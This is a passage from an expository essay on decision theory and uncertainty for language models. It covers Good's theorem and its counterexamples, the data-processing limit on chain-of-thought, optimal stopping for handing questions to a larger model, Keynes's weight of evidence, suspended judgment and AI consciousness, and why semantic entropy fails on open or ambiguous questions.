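4. She takes account of everything she learns, including how the evidence reached her.
5. Getting the evidence doesn't change what the acts are worth or the facts they depend on.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to cases where she is uncertain of what she learned, such as when she glimpses a sign in poor light.

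Gathering evidence almost always takes a language model time and tokens. The forum post in case (a) is worth reading if the time and tokens needed are worth less than 0.6 points, while the one in case (c) is not worth reading, however little time and however few tokens it takes.

A reasoner who doesn't follow Bayes' rule can lower her average score by looking at more evidence, even when looking carries no penalty. If she believes whatever she read last, she would be right only 60% of the time in case (c), and her average score would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. A model that gives too much weight to the latest search result similarly risks a worse answer with each additional search.

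Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that the theorem also fails under plausible decision theories for people whose probabilities are imprecise, such as a range from 20% to 70%. For example, a fair coin and a coin of completely unknown bias are both tossed. A bet wins 3 points if the fair coin lands heads and loses 2 if it lands tails, so it is worth 0.5 points on average. Someone then reveals whether the two coins match. If they do, the chance that the fair coin landed heads equals the second coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they don't, it equals the second coin's chance of tails, which is just as unknown. A cautious person who judges bets by the worst probability in her range would accept the bet before hearing this. She would refuse it afterwards whatever she heard, so she would give up points to avoid hearing it.

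Evidence can lower a reader's expected score when she doesn't know how it was selected. Suppose the forum publishes only posts that read "open", and she treats each post as 80% reliable. Her credence starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 after one post, whether or not the museum is open. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 2, she would have abstained without the post and scored 0. After reading it, she answers "open" and on average scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

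If she had known the forum's policy, her credence would have stayed at 0.5. If she had only suspected it, she could have assigned that suspicion a probability and adjusted for it, and Good's theorem would still have applied. She lost because she considered the post's content but ignored why she was seeing it. A model using a search engine is in a similar position, because it rarely has information about how the engine chose and ranked the results. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* traces the problem to the assumption that the things one might learn form a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. It argues that this assumption fails in realistic cases, since a person who learns a fact also learns that she now knows it.

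The same post describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography, but would prefer the biography if she first learned who the villain was, because that free information would spoil the novel. Some defenders of the theorem reply that in such cases learning itself makes the person worse off, and that the calculation should include this loss. That reply works for the novel. It is harder to apply when someone has predicted whether the person will look and set the payoffs accordingly, as in another of the post's examples, because looking is then evidence about the payoffs but does not cause them.

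### What thinking can add

A forum post comes from outside the model. A chain of thought does not, because the model produces it from the prompt, its own weights and random sampling. The data-processing inequality limits what such a product can contain. If Y carries some information about X, and Z is computed from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the same measure as in the entropy formula. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes, the inequality also covers randomised processing, so sampling tokens at random does not get around it. A chain of thought therefore adds no information about the world beyond what the prompt and the weights already contain. A search result or a reply from the user can add some, because it enters from outside.

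Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, give an example from school algebra. A pupil is asked for (−2)² and answers −4. She may have read the expression as −(2²), or she may have multiplied −2 by 2. If these are the only explanations and are equally likely, any diagnosis is right half the time, however long a model reasons about it. Asking for (−3)² can distinguish them, because the first mistake gives −9 and the second gives −6. Xu and Yu prove that a chain of thought produced only from the original question and answer carries no additional information about the cause. They note that this result does not imply that longer reasoning makes a model overconfident, which is an empirical question.

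The weights matter more when a question is about general knowledge. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, apply the inequality to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which no general pattern reveals. With m equally likely answers, they derive a lower limit on the error rate:

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) ÷ log m

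Here, I is the information the trained model has about the answer. For a birthday with 365 possibilities and no information in the weights, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. This limit is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, but no amount of thinking can bring the error rate below that limit.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish this information-limited situation from a compute-limited one, in which the model has enough information but has not fully extracted or used it. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. Without a search tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged but raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. With the tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. The contrast fits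 the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, since a model with a search tool can use extra computation to find more evidence.

The same inequality puts an upper limit on information, but does not by itself imply that a longer chain of reasoning loses any. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that longer chains compress the original evidence further, because it treats each internal step as another round of processing. This would be right if each step had access only to the output of the step before. A reasoning model normally keeps the prompt in its context while it writes, so the original evidence is still available.

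The ceiling may also be far above what a model can use at first glance. Mutual information assumes a reasoner with unlimited computing power, for whom the product of two twelve-digit numbers is as obvious as the numbers themselves. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reasoner with a limited set of predictors, V. Their measure is

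I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V is the lowest average prediction error that any predictor in V can achieve, measured on a logarithmic scale. If V includes every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing X can increase its usable information about Y.

For example, suppose V contains only predictors that cannot multiply, and Y is a middle digit of the product of two twelve-digit numbers. Given the two numbers, the best such predictor can do little better than assign 10% to each digit, which leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty. Once a model has written out the multiplication, the same predictor can read off the digit. The calculation added no information about the world, but it made about 3.3 bits usable. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted and plain versions contain the same information in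 the ordinary sense, but people can use only the plain one.

More computation doesn't always help a reasoner with limited computing power, even when the answer follows from known rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret key into a long string of digits. If the generator is strong, no practical amount of computing will help someone without the key predict the next digit noticeably better than chance. The paper also cites AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, as a case where computation from simple rules produced a great deal of useful knowledge. The two cases differ in whether a reasoner with limited computing power can find a pattern.

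### The value of computation

The value of computation applies the idea behind the value of information to thinking. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines it as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating. Unlike the value of information, it already includes the cost. *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, is the standard reference. It treats computations as actions that a program should choose between. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes Russell and Wefald's book on the subject, lists two reasons not to compute: the time required may outweigh the gain, or the result may make no difference.

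Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question in mathematics, with the same scoring as for the museum. Answering now scores 0.4 on average. A careful check would give the right answer 95% of the time and raise the average score to 0.9. If 0.05 points are deducted for every 1,000 tokens and the check takes 4,000, the value of computation is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the check takes 12,000 tokens, the value is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the model should answer at once.

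Good's theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian, who would never need to check whether more thinking is worthwhile, so it gives no direct guarantee about thinking. A real reasoner has to estimate how much a calculation will help before doing it. Because that estimate also takes computation, in practice it has to be quick.

Several recent methods try to determine how much reasoning a language model should do. *Re-FORC* (2025) gives a model three choices after each stretch of reasoning: continue, stop and answer, or switch to another model. It aims to maximize expected reward minus a fixed penalty per token. *PORA* (2026) compares how well a model would do under two different reasoning limits from the same point in a task. *MetaCtrl* (2026) argues that the question alone gives limited evidence about how much reasoning a particular model will need, so a controller should keep reassessing the value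 of more reasoning as the chain develops. It describes overthinking as a failure to do this.

### Optimal stopping

A reasoner that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. In case (c), reading one forum post is worth nothing, but reading six independent posts of the same quality is worth about 0.002 points. If all six read "closed", credence would fall from 0.9 to 0.44 and the answer would change.

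Optimal stopping deals with this by considering the whole sequence of steps. At each step, the reasoner compares stopping now with taking one more step and choosing as well as possible from then on. The usual method, dynamic programming, starts at the last step, where the choice is simple, and works backwards.

Shaikh applies it to a small model that can hand a question to a larger one partway through its answer. Let b be the probability that the small model's finished answer will be right, given the signals so far. Each step costs κ, handing over costs γ, a wrong answer costs L, and the larger model is right with probability q. The lowest expected cost from the last step, T, is

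V_T(b) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, (1 − b)L}

and from any earlier step, t, it is

V_t(b) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(b′)]}

where b′ is the updated probability after the next signal. The first term in each formula is the cost of handing over. The second is the cost of answering at the last step, or of continuing at an earlier one.

As a small example, take L = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.15, as in Shaikh's simulation. Handing over has an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Suppose b starts at 0.6 and the small model has two steps left. Each step adds 0.02 to the loss and produces a signal that correctly indicates success or failure 80% of the time.

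| Point in the run | b | Cost of handing over | Cost of continuing or answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End, two good signals | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.04 | Answer |
| End, one good and one bad | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Hand over |
| End, two bad signals | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.91 | Hand over |
| After one good signal | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.12 | Continue |
| After one bad signal | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | Hand over |
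| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.197 | Continue |

The cost at the start is calculated from the two rows above it. The first signal is good with probability 0.56, so waiting costs 0.02 + 0.56 × 0.12 + 0.44 × 0.25, or about 0.197. Waiting saves about 0.05 even though the expected value of b after that signal is still 0.6, as the martingale property requires. After one bad signal, waiting is useless, as in case (c), because even a good second signal would only bring b back to 0.6, and the small model would still hand over.

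Shaikh also considers a simpler rule that compares handing over now with finishing the answer regardless of later signals. At the start of this run, the rule would hand over whenever b is below 0.79, so it would hand over immediately and incur a penalty of 0.25. In Shaikh's simulation of 40,000 questions with 40 steps, this rule handed over 68% of the questions and got 93.4% right. The dynamic programme handed over 40%, got 96.0% right and used less computing.

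A single fixed threshold, tuned in advance, achieved most of that advantage without dynamic programming, reaching 95.8% with the same amount of computation. Shaikh proves that the best policy is always to hand over when b falls below some threshold, which can change from step to step, but in this simulation a constant threshold did almost as well.

Errors in b did much more damage. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing attempts produce the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also handed over fewer questions, because those failures looked like successes. Shaikh concludes that better calibration is more valuable than a cleverer stopping rule. The simulation supports this when the signals are independent and informative, a condition that Shaikh says real token streams don't meet.

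The only test on real models, from August 2026, used a constant threshold, so the dynamic programme remains untested outside simulation. Shaikh paired two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 257 short programming tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3%. When it could hand over to the larger model partway through an answer, the pair solved 74.7% and generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model did alone. That comparison counts tokens from both models equally, so it understates the computation the pair used. To reach about 75% accuracy, handing over early took 30% fewer tokens than letting the small model finish every answer first. Of the 97 tasks the small model failed, the larger one also failed 43, so no handover rule could have solved those.

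## Suspended judgment and the weight of evidence

Shaikh's stopping rules use only the probability that an answer is right, which does not reflect how much evidence supports it. Suppose Ann has a coin she knows is fair, while Ben has a bent coin and treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Both should give heads a 50% probability on the next toss. If each then sees ten heads in a row, Ann stays at 50%, but Ben rises to 11/12, or about 92%.

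Ben's new figure follows from Bayes' rule. If θ is his coin's chance of heads, ten heads in a row have probability θ¹⁰, so his credence in each value of θ becomes proportional to θ¹⁰. His credence in an eleventh head is the average value of θ under those new credences:

∫θ¹¹ dθ ÷ ∫θ¹⁰ dθ = (1/12) ÷ (1/11) = 11/12

More generally, after h heads in n tosses his credence in heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

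| What the person knows | Credence in heads | After one more head | After ten more heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: the coin is fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben: no tosses yet | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Ben: 5 heads, 5 tails | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Ben: 500 heads, 500 tails | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.505 |

After five heads and five tails, Ben's credence is back at 50%, but a new toss would now change it less. The Brier score for the next toss is 0.25 in every row, so it does not reflect this difference.

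In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the missing quantity the weight of evidence. New relevant evidence can raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but on his account it always adds weight. Keynes found it hard to say how weight should affect what people do. The value of information is part of an answer, since Ben may gain from a few practice tosses before he bets and Ann cannot.

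The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a related measure, called resilience, in the 1970s. It is 1 minus the largest change in a reasoner's credence that could come from learning any one item on a chosen list. If the list contains every possible result of ten tosses, Ann's resilience is 1. Ben's is 1 − 5/12, or 0.58, at the start and 0.77 after his ten mixed tosses. Resilience depends on what is on the list. Ann's 50% would not change after any run of tosses, but it would change if the owner confessed that he had swapped in a two-headed coin.

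The philosopher James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), separates the balance of the evidence (how far it favours one answer) from its weight (how much of it there is). The credence itself reflects the balance. Weight usually shows in how tightly the reasoner's credences cluster around one value of the chance, and tighter clustering makes her credence in the outcome more stable. The standard deviation of Ben's credences about θ falls from 0.29 to 0.14 after ten mixed tosses and to 0.016 after a thousand.

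Extra evidence can also make a credence less stable. Suppose Ann learns that her coin came from a drawer where half the coins are bent, equally many towards heads and towards tails. She has more evidence than before and still says 50%, but ten heads in a row would now change her estimate for the next toss.

### Probabilities given as ranges

Joyce also argues that a uniform prior is too definite for someone who knows nothing about the coin. Under that prior, for instance, Ben must assign a probability of exactly 1/11 to his first ten tosses all landing heads. An imprecise probability replaces the single number with a set of numbers, often a range.

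In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley published one way to build such a range. Ben's prior has the same effect as two imaginary tosses, one heads and one tails. Walley's method lets those two tosses split in any proportion, so Ben's range for heads starts at 0% to 100%. After ten real heads it is 10/12 to 12/12, or 83% to 100%, and after five heads and five tails it is 42% to 58%. The width of the range shows the weight of the evidence. But someone had to choose the number of imaginary tosses, and if Ben allowed any number, his range would stay at 0% to 100% whatever he saw.

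The best-known objection to imprecise credences is that they can lead to bad decisions. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga described two bets that a person knows she will be offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if a statement is true and wins $15 if it is false, and bet B does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a $5 gain. A person with a precise credence will accept at least one, because A is favourable below 60% and B above 40%. Someone whose credence ranges from 0% to 100%, and who judges each bet by its worst case, will refuse both and give up a sure $5. Elga concluded that rational credences must be precise.

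Defenders of ranges reply that she should choose a plan for the pair of bets instead of judging each separately. This answers Elga's case but makes the decision rule more complicated. It is a weaker answer to Bradley and Steele's case, where free evidence widened a precise 50% to a range from 0% to 100%.

A range also cannot be given a Brier score, which requires a single number, but it can still be useful in a reply to a user. If she should act only when the risk is above 20%, she can tell from "between 5% and 40%", but not from "about 20%", that the evidence does not settle what to do.

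### What suspending judgment involves

Suspended judgment, or agnosticism, is a neutral attitude towards a question. It differs from disbelief, because someone who disbelieves that the dog broke the vase has an answer, which is that the dog didn't. It also differs from having no view. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, repeats the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's remark that even rocks and numbers have the property of believing neither a statement nor its denial. Starting to think about a question is not enough to suspend judgment either. In *Suspended judgment*, Friedman describes a person who is interrupted while still wondering about a question, and who therefore has no answer but has not yet suspended judgment.

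Some philosophers identify suspension with a middling credence, perhaps around 50%. This fits Ben's coin, but it fits less well when there are many possible answers. A detective with ten equally likely suspects gives each a 10% chance of guilt, which is not a middling credence, yet she can reasonably suspend judgment about whether the gardener did it. Others identify suspension with an imprecise credence, or with a belief that one doesn't know. Friedman leaves open whether an account in terms of credences could work and argues for a different one.

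Her claim is that a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if she is inquiring into it. She gives several considerations for it:

- People suspend judgment about whether it will rain, not *that* it will rain. Suspension is directed at a question, like curiosity and wondering, and those attitudes aim at an answer.
- Suspension and inquiry can become inappropriate together. Someone who learns that Thomas Jefferson never had a Ferrari should stop investigating its colour, and she should also stop suspending judgment about it.
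- Officials suspend a match when they mean to resume it. If they don't, they cancel it.

Friedman thinks none of these is decisive for the step from suspending judgment to inquiring. She uses "inquiring" in an undemanding sense. The question has to be on the person's agenda, so that they aim in some sense to answer it and are at least minimally sensitive to relevant information, but they need not be actively gathering evidence.

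Avery Archer's *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions* (2019) describes a person who is agnostic because she considers the evidence insufficient, but who decides not to inquire because she believes the question is unanswerable. If such people exist, suspending judgment does not require inquiring. Archer's *Agnosticism and the Inquiring State of Mind* (2024) also argues that inquiring does not require suspending judgment, since a person who already believes something may inquire to turn her belief into knowledge, or her knowledge into certainty.

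Friedman had anticipated a version of the unanswerable case, in which someone stops searching but keeps the question open. In her example, a detective has followed every lead on how a thief escaped and expects never to find out, yet can reasonably remain curious. Likewise, a historian may know that no further evidence exists about how often Henry VIII ate custard in 1512 and still wonder about it.

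This shows that suspension and curiosity can survive the end of a search, but not that they must go together. Archer's agent may have no curiosity left. Friedman can reply that someone with no interest in a question probably has no attitude towards it. But a person can care a great deal about whether there is a god, conclude that nobody can find out, and stop trying. If she would still notice a new argument, Friedman could count that sensitivity as inquiry. The word would then mean very little, since a sensible believer also notices evidence against her belief. Archer's position is stronger if inquiring means aiming to find the answer.

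The disagreement has an ancient precedent. In a passage Friedman quotes, Sextus Empiricus, the main source for ancient scepticism, divided philosophers into those who think they have found the truth, those who assert that nobody can grasp it, and sceptics, who are still investigating. Archer's agent resembles the second group because her position includes a claim about the limits of inquiry, and that claim needs its own evidence. Ferrari and Incurvati distinguish an attitude to a question from a stance, which adds commitments about knowledge and reality.

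A language model should distinguish "I don't know" from "nobody can know". A model that hasn't found a film's release date has grounds only for the first. Saying "I don't know" also doesn't establish suspended judgment, since, as Friedman notes, a person can say it and dismiss the question. An experimenter can count abstentions in a model's output, but suspension is a pattern in how the reasoner treats the question afterwards.

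### Maintaining doubt

To maintain a doubt, a reasoner must change her credence when she learns something relevant and otherwise keep it the same. Suppose a model gives a 55% chance that a new bridge will open by June. Rephrasing the question, or asking the model to reconsider it at length, should leave the figure near 55%. News that the builders have lost their contract should lower it.

A stubborn model would also pass the rephrasing check, because its answer never changes. Its stubbornness shows when the answer stays the same after the contract news. A model that hedges reflexively has a different fault. It attaches "I can't be certain" to both the bridge forecast and the total for seven tickets at £12, so a reader learns nothing from the phrase about either. Detecting reflexive hedging takes several questions, some of them easy, whereas stubbornness can appear in repeated answers to one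 question.

A reasoner can learn things by thinking, such as the value of a digit of pi. A model may also notice halfway through its chain of thought that it misread the question. But it should not become steadily more confident just because it has written more in favor of one side. A rise in confidence that it could predict in advance would violate the martingale property.

How much new evidence should change an estimate depends on the estimate's resilience. If Ben starts at 50%, a head on his first toss should change his estimate a lot, but one more head after a thousand tosses should barely change it. A test that rewards a model for keeping its estimate steady therefore has to establish how much evidence supports the initial estimate.

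### A model asked whether it is conscious

Consciousness here means having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be the system. A user who asks a model whether it is conscious raises most of these difficulties at once. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that suspending judgment is the right response to the general question of whether an AI could be conscious. The argument has two premises:

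1. A verdict on AI consciousness should rest on solid scientific evidence, not on intuition, dogma or speculation.
2. The available evidence does not support a verdict in either direction.
3. The only justifiable position is therefore agnosticism.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. What scientists know about consciousness comes almost entirely from living organisms. One side holds that a brain's functional organisation would produce consciousness on silicon chips too. The other holds that consciousness depends on biological processes, so a copy on chips would only be a simulation. According to the University of Cambridge, where McClelland works, he thinks both sides go well beyond the evidence. Functional organisation and biology occur together in every uncontroversial case of consciousness, so we cannot tell from those cases which of them matters.

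McClelland holds that the evidence justifies no particular level of confidence, not even 50%. His agnosticism is therefore closer to a very wide range of credences than to Ben's uniform prior. He calls it "hard-ish" because he sees an epistemic wall blocking an answer but does not claim that the wall is permanent.

Critics of this argument can say that people can estimate a probability even when they doubt which theory is right. The research group Rethink Priorities took that approach in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines observable indicators with several competing stances on what consciousness is. Forecasters treat other questions on which experts disagree the same way. The approach also takes new evidence into account, which a flat refusal to estimate might not do.

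In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) objects to probabilistic assessments in general because researchers disagree about which markers count, how much weight each deserves, and whether markers found in animals apply to machines. These disagreements make the margin of error large, which matters most near a threshold. If a policy protects any system with more than a given chance of being sentient, and the plausible range lies on both sides of that figure, we cannot tell whether the policy applies. This is a strong objection to relying on one number, but a weaker objection to estimating at all, because a wide range can still exclude some values and can narrow later.

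Other researchers try to address the shortage of evidence. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes building artificial agents from scratch in controlled environments and watching which structures related to consciousness appear. Researchers could then trace each structure to the task that produced it. This would enlarge the sample beyond organisms, but deciding whether such a structure comes with experience would still require the disputed theory of consciousness. The same paper reports an argument by Taylor that large differences between humans and AI programs do not show that the programs lack consciousness, just as large differences between humans and octopuses do not show that octopuses lack it. An agnostic can accept this argument, because it counts against confidently denying that programs are conscious but gives no positive reason to think they are.

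*Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues that science will never settle whether AI is conscious, and reports what Anthropic's model Claude wrote after receiving a draft of the essay. Claude compared itself to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a person follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding them, and wrote that whether this room "has an inside" is something "I cannot determine". Claude added that, whether or not it has experiences, the essay was right that the question is unanswerable.

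Claude's answer sounds like suspended judgment but is weak evidence of it, because Claude had just read an argument for that conclusion and agreed with it. A better check would give the model an equally polished essay for the opposite conclusion and see whether its answer reversed. Even a stable answer would reveal little about consciousness itself, because models learn from a great deal of human writing about inner experience.

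McClelland's later paper identifies a part of the question that research can address. In his usage, sentience requires both consciousness and valenced states, which would feel good or bad if they were conscious. He gives the example of sharks, which lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart, so biologists can rule out colour experience in sharks without deciding whether sharks are conscious. Similarly, showing that an AI has no valenced states would rule out its sentience without settling whether it is conscious. Finding such states would show only that the AI would be sentient if it were conscious.

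One objection is that an unfelt feeling makes no sense. McClelland answers that researchers need only identify states that *would* have valence if conscious. He accepts that these assessments will be uncertain too, but expects further research to reduce that uncertainty, as in ordinary science. Similarly, *AI and Consciousness* (2026) recommends agnosticism about whether AI is conscious and turns to why people perceive it as conscious, which researchers can study now.

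In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI asks the assistant not to claim confidently that it has or lacks consciousness, and to acknowledge the debate if a user presses. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Anthropic writes that it could have trained Claude to deny being a moral patient, but that the evidence does not support such confidence. It also declines to treat Claude's reports about its own consciousness as evidence of whether it is conscious.

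Both documents are more neutral about present systems than McClelland's 2024 paper, although they may look like applications of it. McClelland applies his agnosticism to harder future cases and thinks it appropriate to deny that current language models are conscious. A model that cited him for "nobody can say whether I am conscious" would therefore misreport him. An accurate answer would be that experts disagree about whether the evidence justifies a denial, and that even some agnostics about artificial consciousness think it justifies one for today's models.

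### What an answer can contain

When doubt remains, a useful answer can still give a best guess, a probability, the reason for the doubt and what evidence would reduce it. Suppose a user asks whether a new glue will hold on wet wood. A model could reply that it probably will (about 65%), but that the maker tested it only on dry wood and just two boat builders have reported results. It could add that she would learn more by gluing two wet scraps together overnight than by reading further. She can then see from the small number of reports that the evidence behind the 65% has little weight, and she can add to it by running the test.

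Questions about consciousness are in doubt because no accepted theory explains which physical systems have experiences. Such a theory would change the answer. If the model gives a probability, it should also list the assumptions the figure depends on.

OpenAI's Model Spec offers a rule of thumb that models should mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. By default, they should express it in ordinary phrases rather than percentages, unless the user wants numbers. The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking does not specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, so it does not set the confidence below which a model should abstain.

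Anthropic's constitution treats calibration as part of honesty. It asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, even if that means disagreeing with an official body. It also counts a common form of hedging, giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, as a failure of honesty.

The two approaches can differ on small doubts. If a model is 90% sure that a museum opens on Mondays and the user will walk past it anyway, OpenAI's rule of thumb gives little reason to mention the remaining 10%. Anthropic's standard still discourages a tone of complete certainty, though a single "probably" would satisfy it. Neither rule distinguishes Ann's 50% from Ben's. A model following either rule could tell both users "it's a coin toss" without mentioning that Ben could learn more by tossing his coin a few times.

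## Whether a model can tell what kind of doubt it has

A model can tell Ben that a few tosses would help only if it can distinguish his kind of doubt from Ann's. The same problem arises with ordinary questions. Suppose a researcher puts three questions to a model ten times each, and the answers split evenly every time:

- "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Five answers name the Royalists and five the Parliamentarians.
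- "When did the series *The Office* end?" Five answers give 2003 and five give 2013.
- "Was this minor painter born in Ghent or Bruges?" Five answers give each city.

The Civil War question is open, so either answer is right. The question about *The Office* is ambiguous, because the British series ended in 2003 and the American one in 2013, so a good reply asks which one the user means or gives both dates. The painter was born in one city, but the model doesn't know which, so it should search or admit that it doesn't know. A confidence of 50% doesn't help the model choose among these replies.

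### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a widely used measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. Ask the question repeatedly, letting the model pick its tokens at random each time. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, collected 30 answers per question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model compares them in pairs and puts two answers together if each implies the other, so "2013" and "It ended in 2013" count as one answer.
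3. Work out each group's share of the answers, p, and calculate the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. Some versions also weight each answer by the probability the model gave it.

Suppose the ten answers about *The Office* were "2013" three times, "It ended in 2013" twice, "2003" three times and "In 2003" twice. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.97 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives two groups of five and an entropy of 1 bit, so the other 0.97 bits came from differences in wording.

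The questions about the Civil War and the painter also have a semantic entropy of 1 bit, because the third step uses only the sizes of the groups, which are the same for all three questions.

### What answers alone cannot reveal

A better formula would not solve this problem. Tomov and colleagues compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with the true distribution, p\*. For the painter, p\* gives one city a probability of 100%. For an open question, it is spread over the valid answers. They then divide the total uncertainty as follows:

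total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

H(p\*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which Tomov and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty. The other term, which they call epistemic uncertainty, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra logarithmic penalty for forecasting p when p\* is correct. It is zero only when p and p\* match. Because it measures the model's actual error, it differs from the mutual information that other researchers call epistemic uncertainty.

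Their proof takes any p over K possible answers:

1. The true distribution might be exactly p, in which case the model's error is zero.
2. It might instead put all its probability on the answer the model considers least likely. The model gave that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so its error is at least log K.
3. Any measure calculated from p alone has the same value in both cases, so it cannot separate a perfect model from a badly mistaken one.

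If both Civil War factions are equally good answers, the model's 50/50 split between them has an error of 0 bits. The same split has an error of 1 bit on the question about the painter, because only one answer is correct.

The proof depends on the true distribution of answers being allowed to take any form. If every question has a single right answer, a model that splits its probability evenly between two answers gives the right one at most 50%. High entropy then guarantees a large error, which makes semantic entropy useful. Researchers have mostly tested such measures on quizzes like TriviaQA, where each question does have a single right answer.

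Combining several models does not avoid the difficulty. If each of two models assigns all its probability to a different faction, they disagree as much as possible, yet their average is the correct 50/50 split.

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p\*. They took questions with several valid answers and counted how often English Wikipedia supported each answer. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so they set p\* at 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. This produced two datasets, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions.

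Each score below is the probability that, when two questions are compared, the one with the higher estimated uncertainty also has the larger true error. Random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover the models tested.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
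| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe of activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The contrast was sharper for larger models. From the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to the 27-billion-parameter one, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model's answers often vary because it hasn't learned a correct one, so high entropy indicates a lack of knowledge. A larger model's answers may vary because it has learned several correct ones.

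The Wikipedia counts are the weakest part of this experiment. A model that always answered "Elsa" would be right every time, but by this measure its error would be about 1.3 bits, compared with 0.09 bits for one that picked Elsa or Anna at random. The instruction-tuned models answered most questions nearly the same way every time, so some of the "error" in the table may be harmless repetition. The proof does not depend on the counts, and the scores changed little when the researchers counted mentions in other collections of text.

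### Open and ambiguous questions cause opposite errors

In *Why Don't You Know?* (April 2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues avoided estimated frequencies by writing three versions of each question. One has a single right answer, another accepts any of several, and a third leaves out a detail needed to answer. They made 539 such sets, which human annotators checked. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, none of them a reasoning model: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4.1.

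Each measure's score reflects how much the remaining answers improved when a system withheld the most uncertain ones. A score of 1 matches a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than withholding answers at random. Averaged over the five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one answer, 0.429 on those with several, and 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions. All 16 measures did worse in both of the latter settings than on questions with one answer. Stated confidence fell furthest on questions with several answers, from 0.611 to 0.262, although it held up well for GPT-4.1.

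Uncertainty scores moved in opposite directions for questions with several good answers and for ambiguous questions. If a question has N equally good answers and the model knows them all, each gets a probability of about 1/N, so a well-informed model looks unsure. On ambiguous questions, the models usually chose one interpretation and answered confidently. They almost never asked for clarification, and their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions.

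The even split for *The Office* was therefore a favourable example. A real model might answer "2013" ten times out of ten, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. A system that withholds its least certain answers would show this answer but withhold good answers to open questions.
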